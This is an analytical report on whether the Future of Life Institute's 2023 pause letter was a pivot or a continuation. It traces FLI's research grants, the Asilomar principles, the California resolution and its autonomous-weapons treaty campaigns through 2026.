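# The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter: continuation or pivot?

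## What is meant by a pivot, and what is the Future of Life Institute?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI). On 22 March 2023 it published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", calling on AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Observers often place this pause letter at the start of a general shift by AI safety organisations from research towards policy and public campaigning.

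FLI is an awkward example of a pivot because it had spent years before the 2023 letter writing open letters, campaigning for weapons bans and lobbying on AI law. Either the letter continued that work more prominently, or FLI changed, in which case it should be possible to say what changed and when.

### FLI in outline

Five people founded FLI in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark (MIT) and Anthony Aguirre (University of California, Santa Cruz), the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. It officially launched on 24 May with a panel discussion at MIT, chaired by the actor Alan Alda (Tegmark, 2014, *FLI launch event @ MIT*). The programme covered AI, synthetic biology, personal genetics and economics. It also already included autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack.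 The physicist Frank Wilczek discussed these weapons along with near-term AI, and Tallinn discussed the long-term scenarios.

The founders meant FLI to do outreach more than research. According to FLI's *About us* page, volunteers ran it at first, with Krakovna coordinating them. When FLI invited proposals for its first research grants, the computing magazine Communications of the ACM described it as "a volunteer-run research and outreach organization".

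FLI now describes its mission as steering powerful new technology "towards benefiting life" and away from extreme risks on a large scale. In *Our mission*, it lists six kinds of work: policy development and advocacy, outreach and education, research, grantmaking, building new institutions, and bringing together people who would not otherwise meet. It focuses mostly on AI, military uses of AI and nuclear war, and gives less attention to biological risk and climate change.

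Sources differ on who leads FLI because the titles changed and older text stayed online. Aguirre is now President and CEO, Tegmark is Founder and Chair, and all five founders still sit on the board, according to Future of Life Institute's *Our people*. Picture captions on FLI's late-2026 home page match those titles. Tegmark was still president in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Max TEGMARK* (2025), a profile on the website of a Singapore AI conference. A mid-2025 copy of FLI's home page also lists him as president. Aguirre was previously Executive Director. Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre* includes both of his titles, the new one at the top and the old one in the biography underneath.

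### The pivot narrative

The pivot narrative is the claim that AI safety organisations turned from research to policy and public communication after ChatGPT appeared. An early version was a complaint from inside the field. In mid-2023 Ras1513, a pseudonymous user, posted *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023) on LessWrong, a web forum where people who work on alignment debate it. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Ras1513 asked why there had been no "battle plans in the basement of the pentagon" for the day the public started to care.

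The complaint was narrower than its title. It did not cover technical research or outreach to neighbouring experts, where "great effort was clearly made". Ras1513 thought a second line of work had been missing since about 2010: media training, teaching material for every level of education, slogans, and paid policy advocates with contacts in politics.

Some who replied agreed. One, who organised volunteers to explain AI safety to newcomers, wrote that the movement had "dropped the ball pretty hard on basic prep". A former member of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, blamed a shortage of people, saying colleagues had sketched a project on communicating about extreme risks but nobody had time for it. Another commenter recalled that in the early 2000s people expected "some bright guy building AI in his basement", and a public campaign aimed at governments would have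 done little about that. A researcher at an AI company had followed a different plan, talking in detail with small groups and advising people who make important decisions, and thought it had worked fairly well, though it leaves little public trace.

Others did not accept the question. One wrote, "I reject the premise," and argued that public communication had gone well since ChatGPT because of twenty years of groundwork. A commenter in Washington estimated having 10 to 20 close acquaintances who worked on AI policy, and having met perhaps 100 more such people once or twice. The commenter said most of them had been active since before 2022 and few regularly read LessWrong. Ras1513 conceded that "significant groups" were doing useful work that was not visible on the forum.

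That concession weakens the narrative, because part of what looked like a turn in 2023 was people on one forum noticing work that others had been doing elsewhere. It does not fully answer the complaint, since a hundred policy staff in Washington are not a public campaign, and the numbers are one person's impression.

A later version, with a different starting point, comes from *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published towards the end of 2025 by Transformer, which covers AI. The article said the field had historically played an "inside game": safety researchers took jobs at AI companies, and others went into government or lobbied from think tanks. Over the previous two years, it reported, some had moved to protests, hunger strikes and visible campaigning. It also cited a report by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, that found most advocacy to be "expert-driven, slow-moving,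 and disconnected from broader public energy". The writer Anton Leicht, quoted on the other side, thought a mass movement would "muddy the policy conversation". He objected to the move as unwise but did not dispute that some people were making it.

These two accounts disagree about what the field turned away from. According to Ras1513, the field had previously focused on research and done hardly any politics. According to Transformer, it already worked through lobbying and government posts, and only the appeal to the public was new. An organisation that lobbied officials in 2021 would fit the second account but count against the first. One that made films for a mass audience in 2017 would fit neither, and FLI released such a film, *Slaughterbots*, that November.

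### Five things that can change

In this report, a pivot is a change in what an organisation mainly does or demands, rather than growth in what it already did. Five things can change separately, and each needs its own evidence.

| What can change | Meaning | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The purpose an organisation sets itself | Dated copies of its mission statement |
| Methods | The means it uses: grants, conferences, letters, films, lobbying | Dated outputs; spending by type of work; lobbying records |
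| Demands | What it asks others to do | The wording of letters and position papers, set side by side |
| Targets | The people or bodies its demands address | Named addressees; staff job titles |
| Scale | Its money and staff | Accounts and staff lists from before and after |

One of the methods is advocacy, which means any effort to change what governments, companies or the public do. Lobbying is advocacy aimed directly at lawmakers or officials about specific rules.

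An organisation can change one of these while keeping another the same. In June 2020, FLI published an open letter urging the European Commission to consider future AI capabilities when it prepared regulation. In March 2023 it published another, calling for a pause. The method stayed the same, but the change in demand may count as a pivot, so "continuity or pivot" needs an answer for each row of the table.

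Any two letters differ somewhere, so a change in demands also needs a test of whether it is large enough to count as a pivot. One workable test is whether the addressee could meet the old demand in full and still refuse the new one. A company can fund safety research generously while refusing to pause the training of ever larger models. Moving from a request for safety funding to a request for a pause is therefore a change of kind, even if the same people make both requests for the same reasons.

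Growth alone can make an organisation meet the definition of a pivot. Suppose an organisation spends $1 million on grants and $1 million on advocacy, and a donation later lets it raise advocacy spending to $5 million while grants stay the same. It has taken up no new method and made no new demand, yet advocacy has gone from half of its spending to five sixths. By the definition above, what it mainly does has changed, even if nobody there has changed their mind. This matters here because FLI received a very large donation in 2021. Comparing each activity's share of spending before and after such growth can settle whether it amounts to a pivot, but totals alone cannot.

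Mission is the only row that a few dated texts nearly settle. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) gives FLI's original purpose as "to catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life". CSER is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England, which Tallinn had also helped to found. An archived copy of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* from 24 March 2022 describes a mission to reduce extreme, large-scale risks and steer technology to benefit life, in almost the same words as today's. The shift from supporting research to steering technology therefore came at least eight months before ChatGPT. The same copy describes FLI's work as mostly grantmaking, educational outreach and policy advocacy in the United States, the European Union and the United Nations. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, including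 an organisation's friends, but nobody in March 2022 could have written the entry to suit an argument about the pause letter.

An unchanged mission statement is weak evidence about FLI's conduct, though, because almost any campaign about technology would fit under "steering" it. FLI has kept the wording in its page footer, for example on its late-2026 podcast page *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*. In mid-2025 the mission statement also stood at the top of the home page, but FLI has since replaced it there with a campaign slogan, "Fighting for a human future".

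### Why FLI's own timeline is weak evidence

Future of Life Institute's *Our history* is a timeline of FLI's work from its launch in 2014 to June 2024. It is useful for looking up events but is poor evidence about them, because FLI wrote the entries afterwards. For example, the entry for the start of FLI's podcast in 2015 names guests whom the show "now includes", and the entry for *Slaughterbots* in 2017 gives a viewing figure that took years to reach.

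The bigger problem is what the timeline leaves out. It omits FLI's July 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, which is odd for a record of its campaigning. It also omits the 2021 donation and the controversy of January 2023, when a Swedish magazine reported that FLI had offered a grant to a foundation set up by a far-right newspaper. (Tegmark replied that FLI had revoked the offer after its checks revealed the newspaper's views.) An organisation choosing its own milestones has reasons to make its development look consistent, but that doesn't explain every omission here, since the 2015 letter would have strengthened the case for continuity.

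A page with an old date can contain newer text. In the footer that now appears below Tegmark's launch post of May 2014, FLI describes itself as it is in 2026, as "the world's oldest and largest AI think tank", with more than 35 full-time staff. In 2014 it had volunteers, and it was not the oldest body in the field, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley was already working on AI risk.

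Better evidence comes from dated documents that the writer had strong reason to get right at the time, such as a letter to a named recipient, a submission to a legislature, a set of accounts or an archived staff list. Job titles are especially useful for identifying an organisation's targets. FLI's current staff list includes a U.S. faith liaison and a labour outreach organiser, and an organisation does not hire for those posts if it only wants to persuade AI researchers. Showing that the posts are new would require a staff list from 2022.

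### The two dividing dates

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. ChatGPT brought general-purpose AI (systems usable for many tasks) to a mass public. The pause letter, dated eight days after GPT-4's release, used GPT-4 as its threshold. In the 104 days between the two releases, an organisation could have reacted to ChatGPT but not to GPT-4 in public use.

Nothing FLI did before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 can be a response to it, though it could be a response to earlier progress. GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier language model, had already changed some researchers' expectations in 2020. Actions after ChatGPT's release may not be responses to it either, because plans take time to become public. One commenter on Ras1513's question, who was raising funds for the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, described cutting back on technical work in 2022 to write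 for wider audiences, partly because wealthy and well-connected people had begun to worry about AI before ChatGPT came out. The same commenter held back a finished paper on AI risk for months and, for better timing, published it only after GPT-4 came out, so its publication date would make it look like a reaction to GPT-4.

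## What did the institute ask of AI developers before 2020?

FLI made its first public request to AI developers in January 2015. For the rest of the decade, it asked them to support safety research, cooperate with one another and plan for very capable systems. It did not ask them to stop building anything except weapons.

### The Puerto Rico conference and its letter

From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI brought AI researchers from universities and companies to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to meet economists, lawyers and ethicists. FLI kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, according to its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). It disclosed the meeting only after it was over, as a LessWrong user noted in *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*.

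Company researchers helped organise the event. Five of the scientific committee's eleven members worked for Google or Microsoft, including all three founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory Google had bought a year earlier. The programme already covered extreme risk, with a three-hour session on an "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI able to improve itself might quickly become far more capable than humans. Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke, and DeepMind's Shane Legg sat on the panel with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

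FLI announced the resulting open letter on 11 January, the date on Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), though the letter's own page is now dated October 2015. As their central request, the signatories recommended "expanded research" to make increasingly capable AI robust and beneficial, which they explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document gave examples of such research, in fields from law and economics to computer security.

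The letter is not addressed to anyone by name and includes no sum of money or deadline. The signatories wanted research "not only" on capability "but also" on benefit to society, which assumes that work on more capable AI will continue, so DeepMind could have met the request in full without slowing that work.

People who disagreed about how dangerous AI was could all support more research on making it safe, which helps to explain who signed the 2015 letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists DeepMind's three founders and about six other Google staff among the first 70 or so names. The fuller list in Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) adds Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory; Jen-Hsun Huang, Nvidia's chief executive; and Ilya Sutskever, then at Google and later OpenAI's chief scientist. Yudkowsky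 also signed.

### Paying for the research

Four days after FLI announced the letter, CSER (2015) reported that Musk was giving $10 million for a grant programme that FLI would run, with most of the money going to technical research. In July, FLI announced the first winners in Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015). It chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, keeping $4 million of Musk's money for later. Musk cited the letter as his reason for giving: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

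Several teams worked on how AI systems could learn what people want by watching them, and one worked on systems that explain their decisions. The programme also funded policy work. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* lists $1.5 million, about a fifth of the total, for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, and $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control". FLI described the centre's subject as AI-relevant policy.

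The best outside account is *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) by Open Philanthropy, a US funder that added $1,186,000 to $6 million of Musk's money. Open Philanthropy was not neutral, and FLI staff reviewed the text before publication, but it includes criticisms that FLI had no reason to want published. Open Philanthropy valued the programme as the first to seek out mainstream academics for work on AI safety. It complained that FLI's figures had implied there were more very strong proposals than Open Philanthropy found. It also thought FLI had attracted too little work on deep learning, the technique later used to build GPT-4, perhaps because finalists heard that requests below $100,000 had a better chance.

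One of Open Philanthropy's reservations was that more attention to AI safety might lead to "counterproductive regulation", though it expected these grants to reduce that risk on balance. FLI may not have shared this view. Still, a major backer of FLI's first big programme hoped that it would help prevent bad regulation, which is very different from funding a campaign to regulate AI companies.

FLI opened a second grant round in December 2017 and limited it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform humans on all cognitive tasks or learn to do so. FLI explained in *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) that it chose this focus because newer funders and research groups mostly worked on nearer-term problems. In July 2018, it gave ten teams about $2 million from Musk's original $10 million.

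Two of those ten grants, worth about a quarter of the money, went to research on how developers and governments behave. Conn's *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (2018) lists $276,000 for Allan Dafoe's programme on AI governance, then at Yale, and $224,747 for a project at Teesside University on getting competitors in an AI race to keep safety agreements. The Teesside researcher, The Anh Han, hoped his models would help policymakers decide when to regulate. FLI was funding research on races between AI developers nearly five years before it asked them to pause.

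FLI's 2017 call for proposals still gives its mission in the wording of 2014, so FLI adopted the newer wording between December 2017 and March 2022. In the same document, FLI referred applicants who might wonder whether it had an agenda on AI to the 2015 letter and the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements it had published earlier in 2017.

### The Asilomar AI Principles

The principles came out of FLI's second conference, held in January 2017 at Asilomar, California. The frontier developers of the 2020s were well represented. FLI's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. FLI's programme lists talks by DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Facebook's LeCun.

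*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), describes how the Asilomar principles were drafted. FLI staff collected opinions from existing reports on how society should manage AI and condensed them into a draft list. They surveyed attendees before the conference and revised the list based on the replies. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, added new principles and sometimes wrote several competing versions of the same one. FLI then asked all attendees how strongly they supported each version. Each of the 23 final principles had the support of at least 90% of attendees.

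That threshold is demanding, but it measures agreement among people FLI had brought together, and it favours wording that few people object to. Six of the principles are relevant to FLI's later demands. The table uses the text from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).

| Principle | What a signatory accepts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Race avoidance | Development teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" | Which standards apply, and whether teams may race in every other respect |
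| 18. AI arms race | The world should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | Who has to act, and whether anyone may build such weapons |
| 19. Capability caution | Nobody should make strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI | What anyone should do about it, and how soon very capable AI might arrive |
| 20. Importance | Advanced AI may profoundly change life on Earth and needs "commensurate care and resources" | Who does the planning, how much is enough, and what happens if it falls behind |
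| 21. Risks | Efforts to reduce a risk must match its "expected impact" | How likely each risk is |
| 22. Recursive self-improvement | Systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly need "strict safety and control measures" | What the measures are, who checks them, and how to treat systems designed for other purposes |

Principle 21 leaves the most room for disagreement. Expected impact normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten and someone who puts it at one in a million can both sign, although by this measure the first should support 100,000 times as much effort.

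People who signed the principles disagreed openly about what capability caution implied. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed that strong assumptions were unscientific but disliked the hint that superhuman AI was close. He thought this distracted from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville wanted researchers to assume that AI would become as capable as possible and to prepare for that.

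FLI had already taken a stronger position on weapons than Asilomar principle 18. In 2015 it published an open letter advocating a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons (Future of Life Institute, 2015). The Asilomar text says only that an arms race should be avoided, and a government could accept that while still buying the weapons. FLI evidently either accepted weaker wording than it used in its own campaigns or could not get the participants to agree to stronger wording.

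Principle 22 comes closest of the six to restricting development, but it still allows a company to build a self-improving system under strict controls. It would not clearly have applied to GPT-4, which OpenAI did not design to improve itself.

Principle 20 matters most for the later history because FLI quoted it in the pause letter. It called for planning with enough care, but not for a pause if planning fell behind. A developer could accept it, claim that its own safety work was adequate and carry on training. FLI took a premise of the pause from Asilomar but added the demand for one in 2023. This weakens the argument for continuity, which is that a duty to plan implies a duty to wait when planning has fallen behind, so FLI was only asking signatories to keep their word.

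The text has no provisions for monitoring compliance or penalising a breach. The signatories also signed as individuals. They included research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI, but their signatures did not bind their employers.

### California's endorsement and the 2019 conference

In 2018, FLI worked with Kevin Kiley, a member of the California State Assembly, on a resolution supporting the principles. Kiley introduced it in April, the Assembly passed it in June and the Senate did so on 30 August, according to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018), which lists 73 sponsors.

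California's ACR 215 is a concurrent resolution, which records the opinion of both houses and creates no legal duty. After reprinting all 23 principles, California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) has two operative clauses, in which the Legislature "expresses its support" for the principles as guiding values and tells the Assembly's chief clerk to send out copies. FLI overstated the measure when it announced that the state had "unanimously adopted legislation" and called it a "new law" in Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019). But FLI conceded in Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

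Kiley presented the resolution as friendly to the industry. He told Techwire, which covers government technology, that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles, and he said in FLI's press release that endorsing them would help California keep its "competitive edge". Years later, when the Legislature considered a near-identical resolution, an analysis for a California State Assembly committee described the principles as meant to put people's wellbeing above corporate profits, though none of the 23 principles mentions profits. Legislators could read very different policies into the text, which made it easy to pass but of little use as a constraint.

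The resolution was modest advocacy directed at lawmakers. It was not lobbying as defined earlier, because FLI did not ask for any specific rule. But it shows that FLI was working with a state legislator in 2018. By then FLI also employed an AI policy lead, Jessica Cussins, who used the occasion to urge other governments to support the principles.

In January 2019, FLI returned to Puerto Rico for a third conference, on AGI. Gronlund wrote in *Beneficial AGI 2019* (2019) that FLI wanted to look further ahead now that many other groups were working on the safety of present-day AI. FLI wanted participants to discuss how to design AGI to help create the best future for humanity, as well as how to reduce its risks. Asking how to design AGI assumes that someone will build it. FLI was still close to developers. Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) lists Daniela Amodei,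 who then managed a research team at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario.

### Was this advocacy?

FLI was a campaigning organisation by the broad definition given earlier. It also used the 2015 signatures to persuade Musk to pay for research, and the Asilomar signatures helped Kiley make his case in Sacramento. The institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) describes the research letter and the letter on autonomous weapons as products of the same Puerto Rico conference. FLI was collecting signatures for both at once, which is fair evidence for the view that it was always a campaigning organisation.

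The other reading has more support when it comes to AI developers. They sat on the organising committee in 2015, and in 2017 they helped edit and vote on the text they later signed. FLI's spending also fits this reading. In 2018 it spent $3 million, three quarters of it on research projects and no more than 12% on any other category. Tegmark called preparing the Puerto Rico meeting on AGI the organisation's "largest undertaking" of that year.

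On balance, FLI's approach before 2020 was to build agreement among researchers and then use it to win over people outside the field. In 2023 it used an old method, an open letter with famous signatories, to make a new demand, that developers stop training the most powerful systems. The earlier process could hardly have produced that demand, which would have had little chance of winning 90% support at a conference where the leaders of OpenAI and DeepMind were among the participants.

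## What did its weapons campaigns ask of governments?

While FLI was asking AI developers only for research and cooperation, it was also asking governments to ban weapons. It first called for a ban in July 2015, more than seven years before ChatGPT's release, and was still calling for a treaty in November 2026.

### The 2015 letter

On 28 July 2015 the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter on autonomous weapons at a conference in Buenos Aires. The idea was Russell's, according to GBH (2015), a Boston broadcaster. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, wrote that FLI had "helped organize" the letter. FLI also hosted it and checked the signatures.

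The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) calls for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The ban would cover armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet preset criteria, but not cruise missiles, or drones whose human pilots choose every target.

The signatories argued that if one major military power developed the weapons, others would follow. Because the weapons need no rare materials, they would become cheap to mass-produce, and terrorists and dictators would eventually get them. The signatories accepted that replacing soldiers with machines saves lives on the owner's side, but thought it would also make going to war easier. They also had a professional interest, since the public might turn against AI in general if a few researchers built such weapons.

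That last argument made the letter easy for people in the AI industry to sign, and researchers at Google and Facebook did. Gizmodo's *Leading Experts Sign an Open Letter Calling For a Ban* also lists Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak as signatories. FLI's website now shows 34,378 signatures for the letter, about 2,500 more than for the pause letter.

Communications of the ACM (2015) reported the letter as an appeal to the United Nations, though it has no named addressee, and Walsh said its purpose was to "help move the UN talks along". Those talks are older than FLI. Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) records that a UN investigator recommended national moratoriums on such weapons in April 2013, and that states agreed that November to discuss them. FLI joined an existing campaign, and its main contribution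 was the support of AI researchers.

### The UN forum and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. It bans or restricts weapons that cause unnecessary or indiscriminate suffering, such as blinding lasers and booby traps (The Seattle Times, *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*). Members can extend the treaty to a new kind of weapon by adding a protocol. They first discussed autonomous weapons in May 2014, and in December 2016 they set up a group of government experts on them.

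Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a protocol. In 2024 FLI counted 119 states in favour of negotiating a binding treaty, 10 against and 59 undeclared. That count overstates support because it includes China, which supports negotiations only "if and when conditions are ripe". But the opponents included the United States, Russia, Israel and India, all of which were developing such weapons or had companies that were.

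Among the opponents, the United States said existing humanitarian law was sufficient, Israel saw "operational advantages" in the weapons, and India did not want a treaty to widen the technology gap between states. One argument for waiting is that better systems may eventually comply with the laws of war. FLI replied in its guide that a machine better at telling people apart is also a better tool for targeted killing and genocide.

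By contrast, resolutions on autonomous weapons have won large majorities when states vote on them. In November 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

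The consensus rule does not fully explain the lack of a treaty, however. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, pointed out that under Article 8 of the convention, a simple majority of members, now 65 states, can call a negotiating conference. Supporters of a treaty have had that majority. A probable reason they have been reluctant to use it is that a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the main producers might stay out.

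### Three campaigns in 2017

FLI's support for a ban on nuclear weapons was unrelated to AI. In July 2017, states at the UN adopted a treaty prohibiting these weapons. FLI says it mobilised 3,700 scientists in 100 countries behind the treaty, including 30 Nobel laureates, and presented a video at the UN during the proceedings. The scientists backed the treaty through a letter to the negotiating states, in which they claimed a "special responsibility" because scientists had invented nuclear weapons, according to the summary in FLI's *Open Letters*.

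In August, founders of AI and robotics companies wrote to the members of the CCW in *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), which Walsh organised and FLI published. The signatories include Musk, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They wrote on the eve of the expert group's planned first meeting, which was cancelled because a few states had not paid their UN contributions.

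FLI presented this letter as a call for a ban in the headline *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017), but the word "ban" does not appear in the letter. The founders who signed it asked states to prevent an arms race and to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". Some of them did want a ban, and Russell, who also signed, said so in FLI's announcement. But as with the California resolution a year later, FLI claimed more than the document contained, this time about the letter with the most signatures from company founders.

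In November FLI turned to film with *Slaughterbots*, a short piece of fiction set in a world where lethal autonomous weapons have become cheap and common. Russell, who appears at the end to warn that the technology already exists, showed it in Geneva on 13 November, in the week the expert group finally met. The screening was a campaign event at the talks, hosted by Stop Killer Robots. FLI puts the film's views at more than 100 million across all channels, so it reached the public as well as diplomats. FLI and its partners made the same demand to both audiences, a ban on these weapons.

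*AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017) quotes Tegmark on how he expected a ban to work. He said the ban on biological weapons had created "such a powerful stigma" that almost all biotechnology funding is civilian, even though some states cheated. On this view, a ban can succeed without full compliance if most researchers and investors come to find the work shameful. Films and public letters are reasonable tools for that, since they can spread the stigma before any treaty exists.

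### The 2018 pledge and a speech at the UN

In July 2018 FLI announced a pledge at another AI conference, in Stockholm. Its signatories agreed that "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine" (Fortune, 2018) and called on governments to pass laws against lethal autonomous weapons. Until such laws existed, they promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of the weapons, and they asked technology companies to join them.

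More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge by its launch (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, whereas research leaders signed the Asilomar principles only for themselves. The Next Web (2018) also lists all three DeepMind founders and Tallinn among the signatories.

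The pledge is the closest precedent for the pause letter, because FLI asked companies to hold back voluntarily when governments had not acted. Tegmark welcomed it, saying AI leaders were "implementing a policy that politicians have thus far failed to put into effect". He later put less trust in voluntary restraint. In February 2026, responding to an ultimatum from the US Department of War, he said safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy".

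In August 2018, FLI addressed a CCW meeting on behalf of nearly 4,000 AI and robotics researchers. Its speaker read most of the 2015 letter aloud and asked states to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Statement to United Nations on Behalf of LAWS Open Letter Signatories* (2018). This was lobbying, unlike FLI's work on the California resolution that year. The meeting's only recommendation was to keep exploring "options", and Stop Killer Robots (2018) blamed the consensus rule for that outcome.

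### From single events to a standing programme

FLI dates the launch of its autonomous weapons campaign to August 2020, which is odd because it had already spent five years on the issue, with letters, a film and a speech at the UN. Its work became steadier after that. FLI published a policy position and a series of blog posts, and in September it hosted a consultation on AI and peace as part of a UN programme on digital cooperation. In 2021 it attended the sessions of the expert group, and it addressed an intergovernmental conference at the invitation of Austria's foreign minister, according to its *Executive Summary of Disarmament Activities 2020-2022*.

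The sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, came out in December 2021, the month of the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. The first film had warned about future weapons, and FLI promoted the second as showing that they already existed. FLI reports that the sequel has had more than 10 million viewers. FLI attended the conference, where for the first time a majority of members said they wanted curbs on the weapons. The United States and Russia led the opposition, and the conference produced only a vague statement about considering possible measures.

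Supporters of a treaty then began to meet outside the convention. The largest of these meetings was in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024, with more than 1,000 representatives from 144 countries and from other organisations, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Tallinn gave the opening keynote and Aguirre sat on an expert panel, so a group that had entered the debate by collecting signatures was now on the programme of a government's conference. Austria's closing summary affirmed a commitment to work "with urgency" towards an international legal instrument, but created no obligations.

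By 2024 FLI was asking for more detailed rules than it had in 2015. Its 2024 guide for diplomats sets out a two-tier treaty. The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people. The second would limit where and for how long armed forces may use all other autonomous weapons. The 2015 letter did not call for limits on that second group.

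In the guide, FLI was also sceptical about the CCW. It wrote that 66 UN member states do not belong to the convention, that it covers only the conduct of war, and that opponents had "repeatedly seized on new CCW mandates as a reason to keep talking". FLI considered the General Assembly the most likely source of a treaty.

### The 2026 Review Conference

Two years later FLI nevertheless backed an attempt to start negotiations within the CCW. In September 2026 the expert group agreed a text by consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), and campaigners hoped it could be the basis for a protocol. Ahead of the Review Conference in November, FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former world leaders. At the forum, ministers and UN officials urged states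 to open treaty negotiations at the Review Conference, according to Future of Life Institute's *Policy and Research*. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a mandate to complete the negotiations within one year.

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November without that mandate. Seven countries, led in public by Brazil, had formally proposed negotiations. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

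The members agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the expert group will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Tegmark disagreed, saying in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that states had decided it was enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

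Nakamitsu has a point, since drafting an instrument goes further than exploring options. But the outcome also fits the pattern FLI described in its guide, in which a new mandate replaces a decision. After eleven years of FLI campaigning, no treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons.

### How close is this to asking for a pause?

The weapons campaigns show that one version of the pivot narrative is wrong. FLI was already calling for prohibition, seeking mass publicity and pressing governments before 2023, and its weapons work continued for at least three and a half years after the pause letter. The two letters also rest on a similar argument, that competitors in a race will build something dangerous unless they all stop together.

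The demands differ most in what they would have cost an AI company.

| Campaign | Who had to act | What they had to do | Cost to a company such as DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons letter, 2015 | States | Ban one class of weapon | Possible sales of such weapons |
| Nuclear ban letter, 2017 | States | Prohibit nuclear weapons | None |
| Founders' letter, 2017 | Members of the CCW | Prevent an arms race and protect people from the weapons | None specified |
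| Pledge, 2018 | Governments and the signatories | Pass laws; take no part in such weapons | Any work on such weapons |
| Pause letter, 2023 | AI developers | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Its most advanced models, for that period |

DeepMind could sign the 2018 pledge and carry on with its main research. It could even benefit, if the 2015 signatories were right that AI weapons would turn the public against the whole field. Noel Sharkey, a campaigner whom FLI quoted at the launch of *Slaughterbots*, said the campaign was "not trying to stifle innovation in artificial intelligence". The pause meant delaying developers' main product, so nobody could have given them that assurance about it.

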